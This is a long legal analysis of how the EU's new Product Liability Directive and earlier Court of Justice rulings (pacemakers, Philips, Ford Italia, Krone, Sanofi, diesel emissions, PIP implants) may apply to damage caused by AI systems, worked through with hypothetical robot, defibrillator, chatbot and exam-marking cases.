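The most disputed defence concerns the state of scientific and technical knowledge. A manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, even with the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant. If it still controls the product after the sale, later knowledge counts too.

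How well this defence works for AI depends on how a court describes the defect. A robot maker might argue that no one could have tested every combination of posture, clothing and light, so the model's failure with this worker was impossible to discover. The worker could answer that researchers have long known that image recognition can fail on unusual postures, and that a test with crouching people would have revealed the weakness. The worker's description seems more appropriate, since the defence concerns the limits of science, not of a company's test budget. The defence could still succeed if no researcher had yet observed that type of failure.

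Member states can abolish this defence. Article 18 lets them keep existing exceptions to it if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They may also introduce new exceptions for specific categories of products if the public interest justifies them. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, Hungary will restrict it for medicines, and Germany will keep it except for genetically engineered products. A manufacturer could therefore be liable for an undiscoverable AI defect in Finland but not in Germany. Under Article 18, a member state could propose an exception for a category such as surgical robots, but it would have to wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion before adopting it.

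Victims have three years to sue from the time they know, or should know, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The general limit of ten years rises to 25 if the symptoms of an injury are slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, and under the recitals an AI system's continuous learning can count as such a modification. Ordinary updates do not extend the period.

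### Whether a general-purpose model is a component

The Directive does not mention general-purpose AI models, but they can fall within its definition of a component, which covers any physical or intangible item, or related service, that is integrated into a product or connected with it. If the robot maker stores a copy of a large model in the arm's computer, the model is an integrated, intangible item. If the arm sends its images to the model over the internet, the model is at least connected with the product, and may also be a related service because the arm cannot recognise people without it.

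The Directive seems to cover AI models, although a provider might object that the recitals mention AI systems but not models, and that a model is only a file of numbers. Software is a product however the company supplies it, and those numbers determine what the program does when it runs. Treating them as mere information would leave the part of the system that makes the decisions outside the Directive.

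It is harder to prove that the model made the robot defective. Suppose the provider developed the model to describe photographs and warned customers not to use it to protect people, but the robot maker did so anyway. The model may be safe for its foreseeable uses, in which case only the robot is defective. Even if the model is defective, its provider can defend itself by proving that the robot's defect comes from the robot maker's design or instructions. This defence would be far less convincing if the provider had advertised the model for controlling robots near people.

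The robot maker must also have integrated the model or agreed to its use. If the factory connects a model of its own choice, the robot maker is probably not liable for it, unless it presented the model as part of its product. According to the recitals, the robot maker does not agree to such a connection merely by making it technically possible. The worker might still sue the model provider, since the model is a product in its own right.

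Many companies publish models that anyone can download for free. If a university does this purely for research, the exemption for open-source software should apply. A company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services has a weaker case for the exemption, because it may be acting commercially even without charging for the download. No court has yet decided whether such a company is exempt. If it is, victims can claim only from the company that built the model into its product.

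### The injured worker's claim in numbers

Suppose the robot arm was sold in 2027, the vision firm's model is defective, and the worker's total loss is €200,000. The factory also has losses.

| Loss | Amount | Covered by the Directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's medical treatment | €30,000 | Yes |
| Worker's lost earnings | €119,000 | Yes |
| Worker's pain and suffering | €50,000 | Yes, as far as national law allows |
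| Worker's private phone | €1,000 | Yes |
| Repair of the robot arm | €25,000 | No, because it is the defective product itself |
| Factory's damaged conveyor belt | €15,000 | No, because its use is exclusively professional |
| Production stoppage | €90,000 | No, because it is a pure financial loss |

The worker can claim the full €200,000 from either the robot maker or the vision firm, but cannot collect it twice. If an accident insurer has already paid the €30,000 for treatment and national law transfers that part of the claim to the insurer, the insurer can seek that amount and the worker can seek the remaining €170,000.

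If the robot maker pays the full €200,000, national law determines how much it can recover from the vision firm. Under the German government's bill, each company's share depends on the circumstances, especially on which of them mainly caused the damage. If the vision firm had hardly tested its model on crouching people and the robot maker had mounted the camera too high, a court might attribute 60% of the damage to the vision firm. The vision firm would then have to reimburse the robot maker €120,000, and the robot maker would bear the remaining €80,000.

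The vision firm would owe nothing if it proved that the camera's position alone had made the robot defective. If the firm were small and had a valid waiver in its contract, it would owe the robot maker nothing but could still have to pay the worker.

If the worker had climbed over a safety fence and a court put the worker's own fault at 25%, the claim would fall to €150,000. If the companies divided this in the same proportions as before, the vision firm would bear €90,000 and the robot maker €60,000.

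The factory cannot recover any of its €130,000 under the Directive, partly because it is a company. Even a self-employed carpenter, who is a natural person, could not claim for a workshop machine or lost orders. If the robot maker has limited its liability in the purchase contract, the factory may have to rely on its own insurance.

### National laws at the deadline

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to turn the Directive into national law. Less than four months before that date, Reed Smith found that only three had done so.

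| Position in the Reed Smith review | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps, but no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

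Germany has since joined the first group. It published its new law on 27 October, giving companies about six weeks to prepare, whereas Hungarian companies had almost a year. Reed Smith expected the Netherlands and Slovakia to adopt their laws in the autumn too. Austria seems certain to miss the deadline, since the consultation on its ministry draft closed only on 12 November, according to Januschewsky. According to the law firm CMS's *Transposition Time*, Northern Ireland must also implement the Directive by 9 December, although it is outside the EU.

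Some national drafts may not comply with the Directive. Denmark wants to keep its own rule on distributors. Under that rule, once the victim has shown a defect, damage and a causal link, the distributor has to prove that it did not make the product dangerous. The Danish government regards this as a form of fault-based liability, which the Directive leaves to member states. A distributor facing such a claim may argue that the Directive's narrower rule on distributors is exhaustive.

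The laws based on the 1985 directive still cover products that reached the market or entered service before 9 December 2026. If the factory bought a robot arm in November 2026, those laws would apply even if the arm injured a worker years later, and the worker could not use the new rules on disclosure and presumptions. The new law would cover an identical arm that the robot maker first sold in January 2027. Because the old laws set a ten-year limit on claims, courts could receive new claims under them until December 2036.

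An update may bring older software under the new law. Under the recitals, a substantially modified product counts as new from the moment of the modification, even if the change comes from an update or continuous learning. If the robot maker sends the older arm an update in 2028 that lets it work without a fence, the new law could well apply from then on. A small correction would not trigger it. Companies that improve a cloud service every week may find it hard to establish which version first went beyond the original risk assessment.

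Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that courts will have to work out when a software fault justifies compensation. Article 19 should help them learn from one another. It requires member states to publish final judgments of their appeal and supreme courts in these cases, and the Commission to collect them in a public database.

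## EU rulings on pacemakers, brand names and printed advice

The new Directive has no case law yet, so judges in the first AI cases will look to Court of Justice rulings on its 1985 predecessor. Those rulings remain relevant where the EU kept the old rule, as it did with the basic test for a defect and the liability of companies that put their name on a product.

### Pacemakers with a suspect seal

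In 2005, the German importer of Boston Scientific's pacemakers warned doctors that a seal inside the devices might degrade and cause the battery to run down early. It recommended that they consider replacing the devices, as Reuters reported in *EU court rules Boston Scientific must pay pacemaker replacement surgery* (2015). The health insurer AOK Sachsen-Anhalt sued the company for the cost of replacement operations, but had no proof that the removed pacemakers had been faulty. Another insurer sued over an implanted defibrillator, which gives the heart an electric shock when it detects a dangerous rhythm. That patient had the device replaced although the company had not specifically recommended it, according to a King's College London case note by Lonardo.

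In March 2015, the EU's Court of Justice answered two questions from Germany's Federal Court of Justice. It ruled that if devices in the same group or production series have a potential defect, a court may classify all of them as defective without proof about the individual device. It also ruled that the cost of a replacement operation counts as damage from personal injury, which the company must pay for, if the operation is necessary to restore the safety that patients are entitled to expect.

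The law firm A&L Goodbody summarises the Court's reasoning in *European Court ruling extends liability of manufacturers for defective medical devices*. Patients are particularly vulnerable and may expect an especially high level of safety. A device with an abnormal potential for damage falls short of that level even before it fails.

Lawyers disagree about how far the pacemaker ruling applies beyond implants. West (2015), in *Defective Products*, reads it as covering only products with peculiar functions and an abnormally high potential for damage that vulnerable people use. Melnitchouk, Pearl and McAdams (2015) regard it as limited to life-sustaining devices, but wonder whether national courts will apply it to other risky products. Lonardo adds that the Court did not define "abnormal".

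Even on West's reading, the ruling should cover an AI model that controls an implant, and probably one that guides a surgical robot. It would not cover a program that sorts holiday photos. A companion chatbot for lonely teenagers is harder to classify. The new Directive requires courts to consider the specific needs of the group for whom a product is intended, and the European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) predicts that this will matter for software aimed at minors. A claimant could argue that these teenagers are as vulnerable as heart patients, but would still have to show an abnormal risk of harm.

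### Whether all copies of a model version form a group

Suppose an AI model in an implanted defibrillator decides when to give a shock, and about 8,000 patients have version 5. The maker then finds that version 5 misses 2% of dangerous rhythms, compared with 0.1% for version 4.

Copies of a model version are normally alike, unlike the pacemakers in the Boston Scientific case, where some seals might fail and others last. A test of one copy therefore shows how all 8,000 will respond to the same heart signal, and a patient hardly needs the ruling to show that a fault found in the group is also in their own device. The ruling helps because it treats the raised risk as the defect, so the patient does not have to wait for the device to fail. The dispute would then be about whether a 2% miss rate is abnormal. A rate 20 times that of the previous version suggests that it is, although the maker would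 have a better defence if every comparable device also missed 2%.

Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, notes that the new Directive takes account of the manufacturer's continued control after sale. For software, it therefore makes sense to group devices by the version they were running at the relevant time, and these groups may not match factory batches. Two defibrillators from the same production line would belong to different groups if only one had received the update.

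Identical copies can also behave differently if they have different settings, sensors or further training. A general-purpose model may be safe enough in a writing assistant but not in an ambulance control room. Proof that one product built on the model is defective would not prove that another is, because the public expects different levels of safety from them.

The ruling on replacement costs may help AI users less than it helped pacemaker patients. For the defibrillators, the Court left the German judges to decide whether replacement was necessary, and passages quoted in Sanchez-Graells's *Don't skip a beat* suggest that a simpler fix might have been enough. According to *What constitutes defective product*, by the law firm Michelmores, claimants had to show that the operation was likely to avert the risk and that no less damaging alternative existed. If the maker can restore version 4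 over a wireless connection, a patient who insists on surgery will probably have to pay for it. The result would be different if the implant's hardware were too old to accept the change.

The insurers could also recover their costs only because replacing a pacemaker requires surgery. Someone who replaces a dangerous household robot before it hurts anyone loses only the robot's value, which product liability does not cover.

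A finding that the whole group is defective does not prove that the defect caused a particular death, but the defibrillator's error rates could help show whether it did. For every 20 dangerous rhythms that version 5 misses, version 4 would have missed about one. So if a patient dies because the device gave no shock, there is a roughly 95% chance that version 4 would have responded.

### Names on a coffee machine and a car

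A consumer in Finland bought a Philips coffee machine, and it caused a fire the next day. The insurer Fennia paid the consumer €58,879.10 and sued Philips for the money. Philips replied that its subsidiary Saeco had made the machine in Romania. The machine carried the logos of both brands, and its CE marking included the Saeco logo and an address in Italy.

Finland's Supreme Court asked whether a company whose trademark is on a product is liable only if it also presents itself as the producer in some other way. In *Keskinäinen Vakuutusyhtiö Fennia v Koninklijke Philips NV* (2022), the Court of Justice held that the trademark is enough. The 1985 directive's list of liable parties is exhaustive, so courts cannot add conditions to it. The rule is also meant to spare consumers from having to find out who made a product. The Court added that a company that puts its name on a product uses its reputation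 to make the product more attractive, which justifies holding it liable. It did not matter whether Philips or Saeco was better able to prevent the fire, because the victim may claim the whole sum from either.

*Ford Italia SpA v ZP and Stracciari SpA* (2024) went further. An airbag failed when an Italian driver had an accident in a Ford less than six months old. Ford's German company had made the car. Ford Italia, which had only distributed it, argued that it had named the manufacturer on the invoice. Italy's Supreme Court of Cassation asked whether a supplier can count as the producer merely because it shares a name with the manufacturer.

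The Court of Justice held that a supplier can be liable as the producer if its name, or a distinctive part of it, matches both the manufacturer's name and the mark on the product. It does not matter who attached the badge, because the supplier benefits from the trust the name creates. If held liable, Ford Italia may seek reimbursement from the manufacturer under national law. The driver sued in January 2004 and the Court ruled in December 2024, so a claimant can wait many years even when this argument succeeds.

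Both rulings should still apply after the reform. The legal blog post *Suppliers sharing names with producers beware* (2025) points out that the new Directive contains the same provision on names and trademarks. *The product supplier as a producer under the EU Product Liability Directive*, by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, concludes that the rulings' effect now extends to software and digital products.

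### Selling another company's model

Suppose a pharmacy chain offers an app under its own name that answers questions about medicines. A software firm built the app on a language model that it rents from a large AI developer. If the app is defective and injures a customer, the pharmacy chain is liable as its manufacturer. Naming the software firm in the settings menu would not remove that liability, since the coffee machine also showed Saeco's logo. A contract that makes the software firm responsible for errors would not remove it either, although the AI Act allows such contracts when a company puts its own name on a high-risk system.

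The pharmacy chain could try to recover the money from its suppliers, but their contracts may prevent this. Bertuzzi (2024) notes in *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* that AI companies could ask their business customers to give up the right of recourse. The Directive's rule on waivers protects only small software companies, so the validity of a waiver in favour of a large developer would depend on national contract law. If the waiver is valid, the company with the best-known local name may have to pay for a fault in a model it could not inspect or change.

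The model developer should also be careful about allowing its logo to appear in the app next to the words "powered by". The *Fennia* ruling also covers companies that authorise somebody else to put their mark on a product, so an injured customer could argue that the developer is liable for the whole app, including mistakes in the software firm's code. The developer would reply that "powered by" identifies a component, just as a tyre maker's name on a tyre does not make it the producer of the car. This reply seems convincing if the wording is clear, but less so if the logo appears alone on the opening screen.

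*Ford Italia* should be most useful against developers from outside the EU. If an American company called Northwind sells subscriptions in Italy through a subsidiary called Northwind Italia, an injured subscriber could sue the Italian subsidiary as the manufacturer. Because the ruling concerns suppliers, a local office that only does research or marketing would probably not be liable just because of its name.

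### Wrong advice in a newspaper

On 31 December 2016, the Austrian newspaper *Kronen-Zeitung* recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and mistakenly advised readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours, suffered a toxic skin reaction and sued the publisher. After she lost in two courts, Austria's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether a printed newspaper containing a wrong health tip can be a defective product.

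The Court ruled in June 2021 that inaccurate health advice does not make a printed newspaper a defective product. According to its press release, *An article in a printed newspaper that provides inaccurate health advice* (2021), a court must judge a defect by characteristics inherent to the product. The Court regarded the advice as a service and the newspaper as its medium. The reader could still sue on another basis, such as negligence, if national law allowed it.

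The Advocate General, who advises the Court before it decides, had given further reasons. Legh (2021), in *Is advice in a newspaper a product?*, reports that the Advocate General would have accepted a claim over toxic ink or a protruding staple, but thought strict liability for the content might lead to similar claims over bad advice from lawyers and accountants, and threaten press freedom. If the legislature had wanted such liability, the Advocate General wrote, it would have said so in "pellucidly clear and unmistakeable terms".

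The *Krone* ruling raised doubts about whether the old 1985 directive, which covers only movable items and electricity, applies to software. Mantrov (2023), in *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage Is Not Covered*, concludes that a program is not a product under the directive. The law firm Linklaters, in *Liability for Software under the current Product Liability Directive*, describes the opposite view as almost unanimous before *Krone*, at least for software on a data carrier. It warns that a strict reading of the ruling would lead to arbitrary results, such as treating a car with a defective autopilot as defective but not a phone with a defective app. Parties to chatbot claims that still fall under the old directive will have to address this dispute first.

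### Whether a chatbot's answer is information or a product

The new Directive covers software but not information. Suppose the pharmacy chain's app tells a customer to take a painkiller every two hours instead of every eight, and the customer suffers liver damage. Bertuzzi expected AI companies to rely on *Krone* in such cases, and they can make a serious argument that the app's advice is information.

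The customer was harmed by reading a sentence and acting on it, just as the Austrian reader was, and not by anything the app did on the phone. Under the European Union's recitals, the Directive would not cover the same sentence in an e-book. In many legal systems, a pharmacist who gave the same advice would be liable only for negligence. The company could also use the Advocate General's argument in its own defence, by arguing that the legislature had a chance to introduce strict liability for wrong advice in 2024 and instead repeated that information is not a product.

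The reply is that the newspaper only carried the advice, whereas a chatbot produces it. The paper, ink and printing did not cause the article to say hours instead of minutes. In the app, the training, instructions and settings determine the dose it shows. If they make the app recommend dangerous doses, the fault lies in how the software works, which is the kind of inherent characteristic that the Court found missing in the newspaper. No independent party writes a chatbot's answer, whereas one did write the article, a fact stressed by Mantrov, who approves of the ruling.

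The European Law Institute, an independent association that took part in the debate before the reform, draws the line in the same place. It varies the horseradish case to show how:

| What the AI system does | Does the *Krone* exception apply? |
|---|---|
| Displays another person's post with the wrong time, unchanged | Yes |
| Writes its own recipe from several sources and gets the time wrong | No |
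| Shows only the post with the wrong time, although many others are correct, because faulty training made it prefer the longest treatment | No |

This approach is consistent with *Krone* and still gives effect to the decision to cover software, so courts have good reason to adopt it. It is harder to apply to a chatbot that searches the web. If the chatbot finds a leaflet with a misprint and quotes it word for word, the company can say that it only displayed somebody else's information. But if the chatbot found ten leaflets and chose the only wrong one, the customer could blame the selection. Many answers fall between these cases because the chatbot has shortened and reworded a source that was already wrong. A court would probably have to compare the answer with the source to see where the danger came from.

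The dispute concerns only software whose output a person reads and acts on. It does not cover a case where a robot arm keeps moving because a vision model failed to report a crouching worker, since the model's output controls a machine. Bertuzzi also points out that *Krone* concerned a finished product, not a component. Under the new Directive, even the traffic data that a navigation system receives can be part of a defective product.

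The company might also argue that it provides a service, since the Directive does not cover services as such. The European Law Institute suggests asking who mainly uses the software, meaning who chooses it, decides when to run it, enters the prompts and checks the output. It compares the distinction to that between selling a car and driving a taxi. A customer who types questions into the pharmacy's app is the user, so the app is a product. If a pharmacist consults the same model and then advises the customer in person, the pharmacy provides a service, although the model's developer may still be liable for a defective product.

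If the pharmacy chain had developed the pharmacists' tool itself, it might be liable as a manufacturer after all under an older ruling. In *Veedfald* (2001), the Court of Justice applied product liability to a fluid that a Danish hospital had made to prepare a kidney for transplant, even though the fluid had never been sold. The Institute is unsure whether the same holds for software closely interwoven with a service. Its whole test is tentative until the Court of Justice rules.

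The Institute expects such cases to reach Europe because thousands of similar lawsuits are under way in the United States. In one of them, *Raine v. OpenAI*, parents allege that ChatGPT coached their son into suicide. The Institute regards a companion chatbot that recommends suicide to a lonely user as clearly a product. A claimant would still have to prove causation, which is harder when the software only prompted a person to act. The app's maker might say that any sensible customer would have read the painkiller's package leaflet. The customer could answer that people use such an app to avoid interpreting the leaflet themselves.

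### Circumstantial evidence about a vaccine

A French man, known in the case as Mr W, received three doses of a hepatitis B vaccine between December 1998 and July 1999. According to the law firm RPC's *Roll up your sleeve*, doctors diagnosed him with multiple sclerosis in November 2000. He and his family sued the manufacturer, Sanofi Pasteur, in 2006, and he died in 2011. Medical research had neither established nor ruled out a link between the vaccine and the disease. The family relied on the short time between his vaccination and illness and on the fact that he had no family history of the disease.

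France's Court of Cassation asked whether judges may infer a defect and a causal link from such facts, whether they may do so automatically, and whether they must require scientific proof if they may not infer them. In 2017, the Court of Justice allowed the inference if the evidence is serious, specific and consistent. Its press release, *Where there is a lack of scientific consensus* (2017), lists timing, the lack of a personal or family history of the disease and a significant number of reported cases as evidence that may be enough. The defect must appear to be the most plausible explanation, and the manufacturer must be able to contest it.

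However, judges may not automatically presume causation whenever certain facts are present, because the 1985 directive requires the victim to prove it. In *ECJ grapples with causative principles in the pharmaceutical context*, the law firm Freshfields doubts that courts can clearly distinguish such presumptions from a generous reading of the evidence.

This reasoning suits AI failures that nobody can fully explain. Suppose a patient with the defibrillator collapses three days after the update to version 5 and suffers brain damage because the device gives no shock. It had responded correctly to two earlier emergencies. A technician finds the battery and electrodes intact, and the maker has received 30 similar reports since the update. Nobody knows what happened inside the model, but a court could still find that a defect in version 5 is the most plausible explanation. The maker could weaken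 the case by showing that most of the 30 patients had a loose electrode.

The maker can run version 5 again on the recorded heart signal, whereas no laboratory could repeat Mr W's vaccination. If the maker has kept both the model and the signal, a court may expect it to carry out this test, and a refusal would make the circumstantial evidence more convincing. If the model recognises the rhythm every time, the patient will need another explanation, such as a fault in the sensor.

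The new Directive contains its own presumptions, so victims will depend less on this ruling when they sue over newer products. The ruling will remain important for older products and where the conditions for those presumptions are not met. Its effect may vary between countries. Wnukiewicz-Kozłowska and Drozdowska point out in *N.W. & Others v. Sanofi Pasteur MSD & Others* that national law still determines how convinced a judge must be, so the same 30 reports could be enough in one member state but not in another.

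## The diesel emissions and breast implant rulings

Product liability law helps people injured by an AI system, but usually not those who only lose money. Suppose that in 2029 a university uses AI software to mark its entrance exam. The provider trained the software on too narrow a set of essays, which breaches Article 10 of the AI Act, and the software marks candidates with dyslexia too low. One of them fails, gets a place a year later and loses €38,000, a year's salary. The candidate has no contract with the provider, and any discrimination claim would probably be against the university.

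A claim against the provider may therefore depend on whether breaching the AI Act is itself a ground for compensation. No court appears to have decided this by early December 2026, and the high-risk duties for exam software do not start until December 2027. However, courts have spent years on the same question in disputes over diesel cars and breast implants.

### What makes a rule a protective law

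Section 823(1) of the German Civil Code protects life, health, freedom, property and similar rights, but not a person's finances as such. Under Section 823(2), anyone who negligently or intentionally breaks a law "intended to protect another person" must compensate that person, and the compensation can cover purely financial loss. German lawyers call such a law a protective law.

A rule that requires builders to light a trench at night, for example, protects people who might fall in, but not a baker who loses customers because the street is dark.

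Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the Bundesgerichtshof (2023), said in a diesel case that a rule can be a protective law even if it mainly serves the public, as long as protecting individuals is one of its aims and not just a side effect. The rule must cover the person and the kind of loss, and a right to damages must fit sensibly into liability law as a whole.

Once the claimant proves the breach, the court presumes that the defendant was negligent unless the defendant proves otherwise. The Bundesgerichtshof acknowledged that it had refused to apply this presumption to rules that forbid a result without describing the required conduct precisely enough. Under the AI Act, a provider might therefore argue that a duty to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy is too vague for a court to presume negligence. That argument is weaker for Article 10, which requires providers to examine their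 data for gaps and biases.

### How diesel buyers gained protection

Many diesel cars reduce nitrogen oxide emissions by feeding some of the exhaust gas back into the engine. In some models, software scaled this back in cool weather, so the cars polluted more on the road. EU law bans such "defeat devices", with narrow exceptions. In 2014, a buyer known as QB paid €29,999 for a used Mercedes with such software and later sued the manufacturer.

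At the time, the Bundesgerichtshof held that the EU's vehicle rules served road safety, health and the environment, not the buyer's financial interests. Buyers could win under section 826 of the Civil Code only if the manufacturer had harmed them intentionally and in a way that offended common decency. In 2020 the court found that Volkswagen had done so by using software that recognised official emissions tests. Using software that responded to the weather usually did not meet this standard, because manufacturers could argue that it protected the engine. A regional court in Ravensburg therefore asked the Court of Justice whether the vehicle rules also protect individual buyers.

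In *QB v Mercedes-Benz Group AG* (2023), the Court of Justice held that they do. It accepted that the ban on defeat devices, taken alone, has a general environmental aim. But it read the ban together with the directive on vehicle approval, which required the manufacturer to supply a certificate of conformity with every car. The directive described this certificate as a statement to the buyer that the car complied with EU law, and nobody could register or sell a new car without it.

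The Court concluded that the certificate creates a "direct link" between manufacturer and buyer. If a car contains an unlawful device, its approval and certificate come into doubt, and the buyer may be unable to register, sell or use it. Member states must therefore give buyers a right to compensation for any damage the device has caused. National law sets the details, but it must not make adequate compensation practically impossible or excessively difficult to obtain. In *The manufacturer must compensate the purchaser for damage*, the Spanish law professor Carrasco Perera (2023) called this the most controversial of the Court's diesel rulings in private law.

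Three months later, the Bundesgerichtshof accepted that the vehicle rules are protective laws, because EU law required a right to damages whether or not the German authorities had meant to create one when they implemented the directive. But the judges refused to let buyers return their cars for a refund when the manufacturer had only been negligent. These buyers can claim the amount by which they overpaid, given the risk that an authority might restrict the car's use. They can claim this even if no authority ever does so.

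The judges limited the sum to between 5% and 15% of the purchase price. In their view, less than 5% would be too little to influence manufacturers, and more than 15% would be disproportionate for negligence, partly because a manufacturer may have to pay every successive owner of the same car. A court can choose a figure within this range without hearing an expert.

### What one buyer received

In February 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Munich awarded damages to the owner of an Audi Q3. The judgment, *Haftung des Fahrzeugherstellers auf Differenzschadensersatz* (OLG München, 2026), set the loss at 10% because the court considered the case average. The lower court had awarded 5%.

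| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Purchase price in 2017 | €44,700 |
| Loss in value at purchase (10%) | €4,470 |
| What the car was really worth at purchase | €40,230 |
| Benefit from driving 131,560 km, out of an expected 300,000 km | €19,602 |
| Price a dealer would pay for the car in 2026 | €13,781 |
| Benefit and remaining value together | €33,383 |

German courts reduce the damages only if the last figure exceeds what the car was really worth at purchase. Here it was lower, so the owner received the full €4,470. If it had come to €42,000, the court would have deducted the excess of €1,770 and awarded €2,700.

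Austrian courts make no such deduction. In June 2026, Austria's Supreme Court, the Oberster Gerichtshof (2026), let a company keep an award of €5,612, or 10% of the price it had paid for a car. The company had bought the car in 2012 for €56,121 and sold it in 2017 for €10,282, with 252,973 km on the odometer. The court reasoned that the loss had arisen at purchase, so later use and resale could not change it.

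If the car was new in 2012, the company would have received no damages under the Munich court's method. The benefit from driving would have been about €47,324, or €57,606 with the resale price added. That total is about €7,100 more than the car was really worth at purchase, so the deduction would have cancelled the claim. In December 2025, the Bundesgerichtshof (2025) let a similar result stand for the buyer of a motorhome.

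### Why official approval was no excuse

The Bundesgerichtshof had also allowed manufacturers to avoid liability by proving that they had made an unavoidable mistake about the law, for example because the authority had approved the device or would have done so if asked.

In *CM and DS v Volkswagen AG* (2025), the Court of Justice ruled out both versions of this excuse. A car with an unlawful device can still match the approved type, so if approval were an excuse, buyers of all such cars would lose their right to compensation. The Court also held that manufacturers are liable for unlawful devices they install later through a software update. It allowed the German deduction for use and the 15% limit, provided the compensation remains adequate.

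National courts have drawn different conclusions. The Oberster Gerichtshof no longer accepts the defence that a manufacturer did not know the device was illegal, and the Munich court also rejected it. But in November 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Nuremberg, OLG Nürnberg (2025), was still willing to assume that an authority would have approved a device because the Dutch vehicle authority had later confirmed it was lawful. That is hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's ruling.

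The Audi's maker also argued that Volkswagen had developed the engine. OLG München replied that the claim is always against the company that issues the certificate, whoever supplied the parts. The carmaker also could not simply trust Volkswagen's assurances in May 2017, when the diesel scandal had been public for about 20 months.

Courts could apply similar reasoning to an AI provider if they treat the AI Act's duties as protective laws. The maker of the exam software signs a declaration in which it takes responsibility for compliance, so it could hardly blame a data supplier it had never checked. It also could not use its own conformity assessment as an excuse, since every provider could then do the same.

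### The certifier of the PIP implants

The diesel rulings protected buyers of a product, while the breast implant cases concerned patients and a company that had not made the implants.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel described in its approval documents. The German certification company TÜV Rheinland had checked PIP's quality system as its notified body, the outside body that EU law requires to assess risky medical devices. PIP went bankrupt after the fraud became public in 2010, so injured women sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland.

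Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had her implants removed and sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud. TÜV Rheinland had announced its visits in advance and not examined these records.

In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (C-219/15, 2017), the Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations.

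The Court also held that notified bodies exist to protect the people who receive the devices, but that this does not by itself give those people a right to compensation under EU law when a notified body fails. It cited its 2004 *Peter Paul* ruling, in which savers could not rely on EU banking rules to claim damages for poor supervision of their bank. The Court left the conditions for a notified body's liability to national law, which must not treat such claims worse than similar domestic ones or make them practically impossible.

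German and French courts then reached different results. The Bundesgerichtshof dismissed Schmitt's case later in 2017 because there had been no sign of irregularities that should have prompted TÜV Rheinland to investigate. In February 2020, it made liability possible again in a health insurer's case. It held that the rules on notified bodies can be protective laws in favour of patients, and sent the case back to the lower court. No German judgment appears to have made TÜV Rheinland pay.

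In France, a commercial court in Toulon found against TÜV Rheinland in 2013 and ordered it to pay each claimant an advance of €3,000. An appeal court reversed that judgment in 2015, but the Court of Cassation overturned the reversal in 2018. In May 2021, the Paris Court of Appeal held the company liable for negligence.

The difference arises partly because French tort law has a general rule that anyone whose fault causes damage must repair it, so the women did not have to show that a particular rule was meant to protect them. But the courts also disagreed about what the certifier should have noticed. The Paris judges thought a careful certifier would have discovered from PIP's purchases that the company was buying too little of the approved gel for the implants it made.

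### Which AI Act duties protect individuals

The AI Act's stated aims include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, but also improving how the EU's internal market works. A court would probably have to examine each duty separately.

| Duty | Whom it seems to protect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on manipulative AI | Individuals | It depends on significant harm to people |
| Checking data for bias (Article 10) | Individuals | It targets discrimination and risks to health and safety |
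| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Individuals | It is meant to limit risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Explanation of decisions (Article 86) | Individuals | It gives the affected person a right |
| Summary of a model's training content (Article 53) | Mainly copyright holders | It helps them to enforce their rights |
| Technical documentation, CE marking and registration | Mainly authorities and the market | They make supervision and trade easier |
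| Managing systemic risks (Article 55) | The public as a whole | It concerns harm on a large scale |

The exam candidate would rely on Article 10. Bias in the software is the kind of danger the article addresses, and the candidate belongs to a group it is meant to protect. The provider could reply that Article 10 protects candidates from discrimination but not from losing a year's salary, just as the vehicle rules protect buyers from overpaying but do not entitle them to a refund. The candidate has a good answer, because lost income is a typical consequence of discrimination in access to education.

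Causation could be a bigger obstacle. The candidate would have to prove that a properly trained system would have given a passing mark. Strong evidence would be three experienced examiners re-marking the essay without knowing the original result and all passing it. The 5% to 15% range would not help calculate the loss, because the candidate has bought nothing.

### Declarations of conformity and the missing damages clause

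The diesel ruling is an inexact precedent for the exam candidate. The Court of Justice relied on a certificate that the manufacturer hands over with the car to reassure the buyer. Under Article 47 of the AI Act, the provider draws up a declaration of conformity and keeps it for the authorities for ten years. For most listed uses, a copy also goes into the EU's public database, but the provider does not have to give one to the candidate, who is not its customer.

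The university's position is closer to the car buyer's. If it paid €200,000 for the exam software and an authority then banned its use, the university would have overpaid much as QB did. At the German rates, its loss would be between €10,000 and €30,000. The university is not a consumer, but that need not rule out a claim, since the Austrian car buyer was a company too. But the university can normally sue the seller under the purchase contract, so it needs a protective law less than the candidate does.

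The ban on defeat devices was meant only to protect the environment, so the Court needed the certificate to connect the ban with the buyer. The AI Act's aims, by contrast, include protecting people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so a court may not need a certificate to find that Article 10 protects individuals.

Providers will point out that the AI Act has no damages clause. Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, expressly gives people a right to compensation for breaches. The same legislature could have copied this clause into the AI Act, but instead it gave people a right to complain to an authority and stated in the recitals that existing rights to compensation remain unaffected. A court could conclude that the legislature wanted to leave compensation entirely to other laws. A practical objection is that if every breach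 could lead to a claim for financial loss, a single biased system might expose its provider to claims from thousands of rejected candidates.

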